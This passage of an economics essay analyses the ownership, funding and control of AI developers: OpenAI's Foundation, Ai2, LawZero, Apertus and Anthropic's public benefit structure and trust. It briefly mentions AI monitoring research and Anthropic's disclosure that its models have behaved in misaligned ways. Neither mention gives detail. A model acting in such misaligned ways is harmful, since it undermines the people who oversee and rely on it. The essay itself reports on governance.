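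The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit's earlier financial claim was worth hundreds of billions of dollars more than this. Whether he is right depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Let $C$ be the most that investors and employees could have received under all the caps combined, and $V$ the total that OpenAI pays out over its lifetime. Under the old terms the nonprofit would have received $V - C$ if $V$ was larger than $C$, and otherwise nothing. If it keeps all its shares and the company issues no more, it now receives $0.26V$. The old claim was better if

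$$V - C > 0.26V, \quad \text{or} \quad V > \frac{C}{0.74} \approx 1.35\,C.$$

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $130 billion instead of nothing. If it pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The Foundation gave up most of the benefit of extreme success in return for a share of moderate success, which looks like a bad bargain for an organization created in case AI transformed the economy.

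For the extreme case, the Foundation did get a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so even if it issued no new shares, it would need to be worth more than $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive shares under the warrant. The shares the Foundation already holds also have value now. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrived, not only afterwards.

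The comparison also assumes that OpenAI would have made as much money under the old terms. OpenAI argues that investors would not have paid for enough computing. If so, the nonprofit would have owned a large claim on a much smaller company. There is some evidence for OpenAI's argument. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* recounts that investors in its two most recent funding rounds had reportedly gained the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls in time. Yet the nonprofit kept formal control and the company went on raising money. Investors may have cared more about the caps than about who appointed the board, or they may have doubted that the nonprofit would use its control against them.

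Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that their different legal structures have led to much the same behavior. In her view, all three have to raise money to cover the cost of training and running AI, and they resolve conflicts between mission and profit in favor of profit. Three companies are a small sample, and Google has always been a conventional for-profit. But her explanation fits the order of events at OpenAI, which loosened its limits on profit after each large increase in its need for capital.

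### A charity with $167 billion in shares

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By December 31 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares valued at another $26.8 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing. The total of $167 billion is more than the net assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. Little of it was cash, and the $26.8 billion is an estimate of the value of distant and uncertain rights.

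The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025. That was 0.02% of its year-end assets, but it had owned the shares for only two months, and it gave away nearly three times what it had at the start of the year. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). The Foundation divides its work into life sciences, protection against the risks of AI, and support for civil society. It has promised $25 billion for the first two, without a public deadline.

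A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it has no such obligation.

Tax exemption is worth far more to the Foundation as a shareholder than it was to OpenAI as a developer, when it did almost nothing to pay for AI research. If the Foundation funds its $25 billion promise by selling shares that cost it almost nothing, it should owe no federal tax on the sale, while a taxable company would owe about $5.25 billion. That saving could pay for a great deal of medical research.

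### Developer or shareholder?

By most measures, OpenAI is no longer a nonprofit developer. In 2018 the nonprofit had 113 employees and did its own research. The research is now done by a company that may distribute profits and is almost three-quarters owned by private shareholders. The nondistribution constraint still binds the Foundation, but it covers only the Foundation's share of the profits.

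But the Foundation has more control than an ordinary shareholder. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, however many shares it owns. Its safety committee oversees safety practices across the whole organization. These rights matter because an organization that cares how AI is developed, like a church that wants to pass on its faith, needs more than a share of the profits.

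Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its power independently. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which opponents of the restructuring published a year after it, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. These nine have duties to both organizations, which could conflict if the mission requires something that would hurt investors. The other two directors are the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

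The *Report Card* also describes contracts between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have personal stakes. One is a $20 billion deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shareholders include Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo. The deals may be good for OpenAI, but the nondistribution constraint gives weaker protection if the people in charge can benefit through suppliers.

An independent board might also find its powers hard to use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company could not operate without its employees, who could work elsewhere and many of whom stood to profit from its success.

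OpenAI still needs capital. According to a report that appeared alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

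Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage in the same way that market growth reduces nonprofits' share. If the Foundation owned 26 of the company's 100 shares and the company sold 10 new ones to other investors, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.6%, even though it had sold nothing. To stay at 26%, it would have to buy 2.6 of the new shares. If the company were worth $852 billion before the sale, those 2.6 shares would cost about $22 billion, roughly 160 times all the cash that donors ever gave to OpenAI.

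## Nonprofit and publicly funded AI developers

OpenAI turned to investors because its founders wanted to build AGI and donors could not pay for it. Developers with narrower aims need much less money. Three of them have no shareholders: the Seattle nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, and the Swiss public institutions that make the language model Apertus.

These developers are a test of Weisbrod's theory that nonprofits supply public goods a majority will not pay for. If he is right, a nonprofit developer should last as long as some people want more of a public good than government pays for. It should shrink or change role once government supplies the good itself or pays others to supply it. The first prediction has held so far, but the second has not, because governments have given both nonprofits money to do more.

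### The three developers in late 2026

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and his estate continued to fund it after he died in 2018. Ai2 is best known for Olmo, a family of language models. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Ai2 publishes Olmo's weights with the training data and code, so other researchers can study how the model learned or train their own version.

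Public money came later, in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to a five-year project in which Ai2 builds open models for scientists. The chipmaker Nvidia committed $77 million to the same project. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million more, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 will use Google's support to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead.

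Ai2 began a week of open releases on November 30, 2026, and the next day published *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, which describes a small model that searches for sources and writes research reports. But its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in 2026, and many of its projects now apply AI to fields such as climate science and conservation. In a job advertisement, *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, Ai2 says it "runs lean" and has a "reinvigorated" partnerships team. The base salary is $166,000 to $250,000, so Ai2 does not depend on donated labor the way Catholic schools once did.

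Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, launched LawZero in June 2025 with C$40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would monitor AI agents and limit what they can do. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that by February 2026 LawZero was trying to raise enough to employ more than 200 people, and that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to help.

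In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it. LawZero plans to open a Berlin office and secure its own computing in Canada, according to Riehl (2026).

Apertus is a public project of two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre has contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time to Apertus and related models. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, has contributed money.

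The team released Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. One of its developers told the Swiss technology company ti&m that the team plans two releases a year. People downloaded the model more than four million times in its first year, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). The number of users is probably much lower, because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

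### Which of their products are public goods

Only some of what AI developers make is a public good.

| Product | Can many people use the same unit at once? | Can the supplier withhold it from people who do not pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, training data and code | Yes | Not after release |
| Published safety research | Yes | Not after publication |
| A lower risk of an AI disaster | Yes | No |
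| Answers from a model on the supplier's computers | No, each answer takes computing time | Yes |

The same model can provide both public and private goods. Apertus's weights are a public good. Proton, a Swiss company that sells privacy-focused software, also offers Apertus 1.5 in its AI assistant, Lumo (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Each of Lumo's answers is a private good because it uses computing time that Proton could have used for someone else. Weisbrod would expect this division of labor, in which public institutions make the public good and a company provides the private service built on it.

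Scientist AI could also provide both public and private goods. If LawZero publishes its methods, any developer can copy them. If it charges companies to use a finished monitoring system, access to that system is a private good. Even then, people who never paid for it would benefit if it prevented an accident.

### A public good that crosses borders

The voters in Weisbrod's model all live in one town, but people anywhere can download an open model or benefit from safety research. Each government therefore has a reason to spend too little, even if its voters all agree on how much to spend.

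Suppose a safety project costs $200 million and is worth $4 billion to the world, with each country benefiting in proportion to the size of its economy. Canada has about 2% of the world economy and Germany about 4%, so the project is worth $80 million to Canada and $160 million to Germany. Neither would pay for it alone, but together they gain $240 million, so they could share the cost and both come out ahead. Without such a deal, a nonprofit could find plenty of unmet demand even if people in each country wanted the same thing.

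There is some evidence that government was buying less safety research than some people wanted. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a government AI safety institute. LawZero's first donors gave it almost as much within months of its launch.

The later public money also had aims besides safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described Scientist AI as a way to strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", according to Riehl. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had already named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation under the alliance, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Other countries can use LawZero's published research for free, but its Canadian jobs and computers mainly benefit Canada.

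Governments can buy that kind of national benefit from companies too. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalized an investment of up to C$240 million in a computing project by Cohere, a for-profit AI developer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) mentions LawZero and Cohere together as investments that Canada and Germany want to build on. LawZero's public funding is therefore more secure if governments want safety research for its own sake than if they mainly want a strong domestic industry.

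Switzerland also wanted a different kind of AI, for example one that supports Romansh. This national language has only tens of thousands of speakers, too few to matter much to a global company. Apertus became considerably better at translating into Romansh in 2026, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com. Weisbrod expected nonprofits to meet this kind of minority demand, but here public institutions did much of the work. That fits Lu's point that governments may serve minorities well where they have political power.

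### What public money did to the nonprofits

If Canada and Germany pay the full C$300 million, they will have supplied about 88% of the C$340 million that LawZero has raised from governments and donors. The National Science Foundation is paying about half the cost of Ai2's project for scientists. Donors paid to start both organizations, and government later paid to expand them. Salamon described this sequence when he objected that government more often partners with nonprofits than substitutes for them.

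Weisbrod's theory can explain part of this. He also expected nonprofits to provide a service before government did, and he showed why a majority might vote to subsidize them. That argument fits Ai2, where the public share is half, better than LawZero, where it is 88%, because a majority has little reason to pay nearly the whole cost of something that only a minority wants. Perhaps a majority now wants more safety research. If so, government could have built its own laboratory, but LawZero already had a research team and a well-known founder.

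Apertus is a more direct test of displacement because it is a government-funded version of what Ai2 makes. Ai2 has kept releasing open models since Apertus appeared, but this is only weak evidence against displacement, because barely fifteen months have passed and the Swiss government would not have funded Ai2 anyway. Free models also do not take revenue from each other, and their developers can gain from each other's work. The Swiss AI Initiative, the program behind Apertus, reported on a September 2026 summit where builders of open models discussed working together.

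Displacement would probably reduce donations first. Gifts to OpenAI's nonprofit nearly stopped once investors were paying for the research, and LawZero's donors may likewise decide that their money would do more good elsewhere. If they do, LawZero will struggle to replace any government funding it loses.

Dependence on government could also affect what LawZero studies. LawZero says it chose the nonprofit form "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", but the nondistribution constraint does not stop a funder from attaching conditions. Having two government funders helps a little, since LawZero could refuse money from one and keep the other's. A larger group of donors would give it more freedom.

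### How far behind the leading companies they are

The largest sums these developers have received from government and industry are a tiny fraction of OpenAI's 2025 research and development budget of $19.2 billion. The table converts C$300 million to about US$215 million and uses an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each of the Swiss supercomputer's processors.

| Funding | Approximate value | Share of OpenAI's 2025 research budget |
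|---|---|---|
| Ai2's project for scientists, per year | $30 million | 0.16% |
| LawZero's commitment from Canada and Germany, in total | $215 million | 1.1% |
| Processor time for Apertus and related models, in total | $30 million | 0.16% |

The table leaves out what Allen's estate gives Ai2 and what the Swiss universities pay their staff, but adding them would not change the comparison much. OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026 was about $50 billion, or $137 million a day, so it takes in more than LawZero's entire public commitment every two days. Apertus's processor time is worth about as much as OpenAI's nonprofit spent on cloud computing in 2018.

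A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation needed to train a language model:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and version 1.5 added 2 trillion more. The total is

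$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{24}.$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Apertus 1.5 therefore used about a third as much computation as GPT-4, a leading model from more than three years earlier. Developers now get better results from the same amount of computation, but that helps the leading companies too.

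Ibrahim reports that some early users called Apertus "unusable". Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap with its rivals but remains weak at important tasks. The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as competitive with the best open models of the same size. Both assessments can be right, because the strongest models are much larger.

In *Apertus 1.5*, the Swiss digital agency Liip compares the new version of Apertus with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family released in July 2026. Liip tested both on a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. The production version runs on Luna. This suggests that Apertus is not yet much of a competitor, since a Swiss agency with an interest in it still uses OpenAI's cheapest model for a local public service.

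Commercial developers also learn from millions of users which answers are useful, whereas academic developers usually get little such feedback. Proton's agreement with the Apertus team should help, since Lumo users can choose to share anonymous feedback. But a developer with few users will still find it hard to make a model that attracts more.

These developers survive in a separate niche. Their share of the industry's revenue must be close to zero, although revenue is a poor measure of market share for products they give away. A small model is often good enough for their purposes. DR Tulu 2 has only 4 billion weights, so a university group can run and modify it cheaply. Ai2 can therefore do something useful with 0.16% of OpenAI's budget, although OpenAI's founders thought a laboratory with too little computing power would be almost worthless.

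LawZero may not be able to stay small. Monitoring AI agents requires understanding what they are doing, which may become harder as the agents become more capable. If a weaker model can monitor a stronger one, C$300 million may be enough for years. But if a good monitor must be nearly as capable as the agent it watches, LawZero will need far more, and would then face the choice that OpenAI faced in 2019.

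### Companies that give their models away

Companies supply much of the same public good. Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released the weights of capable language models, and in August 2025 OpenAI did too. They do this for commercial reasons, such as attracting developers or weakening a rival that charges for access. Someone who only wants a good model to run on their own computer will usually do better with one of these than with Apertus. On this view, companies already meet most of the demand that government leaves unmet.

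Most companies that release a model's weights don't release its training data. Researchers also need the data to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen it in training. heise online's *Apertus tested* places Apertus in a small group of models, including Olmo and SmolLM, whose developers publish everything.

Hugging Face, a for-profit company that hosts models and datasets, also releases completely open models, called SmolLM. Apertus's training data consists largely of collections that Hugging Face created or helped to create. A company can therefore profit from complete openness if it makes something else the company sells more valuable. Nvidia's support for Ai2 may have a similar motive, since researchers who train open models need chips.

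The main reply is that companies can stop releasing their models' weights. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept those of GPT-3 private in 2020 and sold access to the model instead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued publicly and at length for open models in 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it released. A company is most likely to stop when its model becomes good enough to be very valuable, which is also when the public would most want the weights.

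If a company stops releasing open models, the damage is limited because nobody can take back the weights people have already downloaded, and other companies may continue releasing theirs. But an old model slowly loses value as its knowledge becomes outdated and newer models overtake it. People who rely on open models therefore need new releases, and they cannot make a company promise to provide them. This resembles contract failure, and it gives them a reason to prefer a developer with no owner who would profit from withholding the next version.

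The protection is limited, since nonprofits and public bodies can stop as well. Ai2 relies on a few large funders, and the Apertus team relies on Swiss public budgets. Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) reports that Thomas Schulthess, director of the supercomputing centre CSCS, thinks a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. The centre trains Apertus on chips from the American company Nvidia.

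A developer may also keep a model private because of its mission. In February 2019, before it had any investors, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for several months because it feared people would misuse it. LawZero might one day make the same decision about Scientist AI, and the public would then have to rely on LawZero's judgment without being able to inspect the system.

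## Anthropic: founders with a mission in a for-profit company

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it had strayed from a mission they cared about. Rose-Ackerman expected such founders to prefer the nonprofit form, but in 2021 they set up a for-profit company. Anthropic is therefore a test of whether a founder's beliefs can shape an organization that has no tax exemption and may pay its profits to shareholders.

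### Why the founders left OpenAI

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led a group of seven who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the seven thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

These accounts are second-hand, but what Anthropic did next fits them. It had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Singh's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that in 2022 the founders kept their chatbot, Claude, from the public because they feared starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and took the lead in the market.

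The founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals would start to compete on safety. This makes commercial success part of the mission, since a small laboratory that published good safety research would not have shown that a careful company could succeed in the market.

Some people who share the founders' fears think the plan makes things worse by adding another strong competitor. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

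### Why they did not start a nonprofit

If Anthropic had been a nonprofit, the tax saving $T$ would have been close to zero, as it was at OpenAI, and the cost of doing without share capital, $K$, would have been very large. The founders knew this well because they had watched OpenAI's nonprofit run short of money.

Their first investors were people who might otherwise have been donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years, led a $124 million round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropic organization had given OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million, also invested. The round raised nearly as much as the $137 million in cash that donors ever gave OpenAI's nonprofit.

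The next year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed a few months later. It held roughly 8% of Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024, and the first and largest sale raised $884 million. The biggest buyer belonged to an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. A nonprofit keeps a donor's gift whatever happens to the donor, but shares in a company can pass from an investor who shares the founders' beliefs to one who does not.

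The need for capital explains why $K$ was large, but $M$, the value the founders placed on the mission, should have been large too. $M$ favors the nonprofit only if a for-profit would serve the mission less well. If the founders could write the mission into a company and keep control of it, they could get most of $M$ without incurring $K$. Rose-Ackerman's expectation seems to hold best where a believer can start small, as with a school, and where giving up the profit costs little.

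Giving up the profit would have cost these founders a great deal. Each holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which were worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The mission could have influenced them even if they also cared about money.

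### A public benefit corporation with a trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 before the company sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects.

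The law leaves it almost entirely to the directors to balance profit and mission. Only shareholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce that balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has harmed humanity cannot. The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who want to put the mission first. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he would run the company badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

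Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh its mission against profit, but doesn't ensure that they want to. To address this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single share that pays nothing and cannot be sold, but lets the trustees choose much of the board. In effect, Anthropic applied something like a nonprofit's nondistribution constraint only to the trustees.

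The trust is weaker than its right to elect four of the seven directors suggests. Ortutay reports that it can appoint or remove the fourth only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If the trustees wanted to replace the chief executive and the founders objected, each side could fill three seats with people who agreed with it. The vote would then depend on the remaining director, whom the trustees could not remove without the founders' consent. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, can replace its company's whole board.

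The trustees also have no say in daily decisions. A former employee told The Verge that the trust had no meaningful power (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). That may be too harsh, since three directors can ask awkward questions and make a dispute public. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

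### Who owns the company and who controls it

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $117 billion after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). The table combines the ownership figures that Zinner and Lichtenberg took from Anthropic's filings. The two writers count shares slightly differently, and the founders' percentage is an estimate from their numbers.

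| Holder | Share of the stock | Formal control |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | Roughly 10% | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects three directors alone and a fourth with consent |
| Amazon | 14.6% | No general vote |
| Google | 13.4% | No general vote |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | No general vote |
| Other shareholders | Most of the rest | At most 49.9% of general votes |

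The Public Benefit Fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares at the end of 2025. A for-profit company can therefore set aside a very large sum for charity, though the fund, unlike the Foundation, has no control over the AI developer whose shares it holds.

Anthropic's founders gained influence as outsiders put in more money. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in October 2026, before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, both of them Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The founders had no extra votes then. They now have a majority of the general vote and can fill all three seats, although they own only a tenth of the stock.

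They could get these terms because investors badly wanted the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The price might have been even higher with an ordinary structure, but there is no way to know.

Founders who care only about money or power often want to keep control of their companies too, so founder control is not itself evidence of a mission. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, usually so that founders could keep most of the votes.

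### Losses and spending commitments

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Vonk (2026) explains in *Anthropic goes public* that $94.3 billion of this was an accounting entry, made because investors' convertible notes had risen in value along with the company. The operating loss was roughly $1.3 billion, about 4% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was larger than its revenue.

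Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing.

Its spending commitments are much larger than its losses. As of the November filing, they totaled $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure over many years. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate.

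These contracts may limit the founders more than shareholders can. Shareholders without votes cannot make Anthropic release a model early, but owing $70.7 billion within a year gives the company a strong reason to keep its sales growing. Several suppliers of its chips and computing also own its shares, and their contracts set conditions for financing and specify what happens if Anthropic misses its rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used those rights to pressure the company.

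The new capital also gives the founders some freedom to forgo sales. If Anthropic delayed its best model and lost a quarter of its sales for a year, it would forgo about $17 billion, which it could cover from the $117 billion it has just raised. It could not forgo that much every year while also paying for the computing it has ordered.

In their letter to investors, the founders reserved the right to move more slowly for safety, even if that helped competitors. They gave the example of a model they had held back from wide release because it was too good at hacking. Yet Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would take most steps to slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry did. He also thinks the filing understates the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Companies have an incentive to sound normal when they are selling shares, so the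 wording is weak evidence of what the founders would do.

Securities law encourages companies to disclose anything that might go wrong, but Anthropic's risk warnings are still unusual. The first risk on its list is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again. It also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," which few companies have to mention.

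### Do believers work for less, or stay longer?

Catholic schools survived because sisters gave up nearly all their pay, a sacrifice Anthropic's employees have not made. When Meta offered AI researchers very large pay packages in 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers and that many of its staff had turned Meta down, which suggests that some were willing to accept less. But investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and the listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Even allowing for the new shares issued in between, staff who kept their shares have probably made a great deal of money by staying.

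Low pay may also be a poor test of employees' commitment to the mission. Some effective altruists seek high pay so that they can give more away, and Anthropic encouraged this by matching early employees' pledges of shares to charity. An employee who takes full pay and donates half of it may care just as much about the mission, but doesn't reduce Anthropic's costs the way a sister who worked for low pay reduced her school's.

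The evidence on whether staff stay is better. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Anthropic's mission could explain these figures, but so could shares that were rising quickly in value. Google DeepMind's retention was almost as high without a trust or a public benefit charter. A better test would compare people with similar shareholdings and outside offers who cared about the mission to different degrees.

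Believers may also be quicker to leave if they think the organization has changed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety and spoke at the protest two months later. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI for similar reasons. As Besley and Ghatak's model implies, an employer that relies on believers has less freedom to change course.

That check weakens as believers become a smaller part of the staff. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former employees told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Staff could also sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Being able to sell makes it easier for a worried employee to leave, and it gives an employee who cares mostly about money one less reason to stay.

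### Who comes after the founders

The seven founders jointly own a company that holds 50.1% of the vote. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how that company votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the company splits its votes in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The extra votes end if the number of founders in the jointly owned company stays below three for 90 days.

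Ordinary shareholders would then choose three directors, and the trust would become the mission's strongest protection. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trustees choose their own successors, as many nonprofit boards do, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. No church or other outside body can replace them if they lose interest in the mission. In this respect they are more like an ordinary charity's board than the bodies that now oversee Catholic hospitals.

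Four trustees were in office at the listing. Neil Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. They are experienced and have no financial stake in the company, but none built a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good corporate governance but not specifically to AI safety. All seven founders are still at Anthropic, so no one has seen how the trust would work without them.

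### xAI's public benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the same legal form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission.

Musk controlled xAI, which had no independent trust that could object. The people its public purpose was supposed to benefit had no vote and apparently did not know that the company had dropped it. This single case doesn't show how often this happens, and xAI may have behaved no differently afterwards. But it shows that the legal form can last only as long as the people in control want it.

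A Delaware company can generally drop its public benefit status if its board and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve. Anthropic's founders can therefore block such a change as long as they keep their 50.1%, and the trust's directors may also be able to block it. This protects the mission from outside investors but offers much less protection if the founders change their minds.

### Is the mission good for business?

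A cynic could explain most of this by the profit motive alone. Businesses that worry about leaks and errors may prefer a developer known for caution (the trust premium $P$ in the founder's choice), and talented researchers may prefer to work for one. A company seeking only profit might therefore hire a safety team, publish its concerns and create a trust.

Suppose each extra week of safety testing delays a model's release and costs $300 million in sales. The first week wins $500 million in later business from cautious customers, the second $350 million, the third $200 million and the fourth $100 million. A company that wants only profit tests for two weeks. If the founders also value each week of testing at $150 million for its own sake, they test for three. Both companies look responsible, and to tell them apart an outsider would need to know how much business the third week won.

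Public sacrifices are therefore hard to interpret. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The founders may well have expected only to lose business, but the refusal also attracted users.

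Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is better evidence of belief in its mission, because the company was little known and had few customers to impress. It gave up a chance to be first in what became a huge market. However, it was small then, with far smaller spending commitments than it has today. Lévesque concludes that Anthropic now puts profit before its mission, which suggests that its behavior may have changed.

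The most useful evidence would come from costly decisions that customers, recruits and investors could not see at the time. Internal records might show that Anthropic canceled a profitable model, or kept safety staff on a project after managers concluded that no customer would pay for the extra work. A profit-maximizer would do neither unless it feared an accident, a lawsuit or a leak. Records of managers cutting safety work whenever it stopped helping sales would support the cynic. Anthropic's quarterly reports will show how much it spends, but they probably won't show the reasons for its spending.
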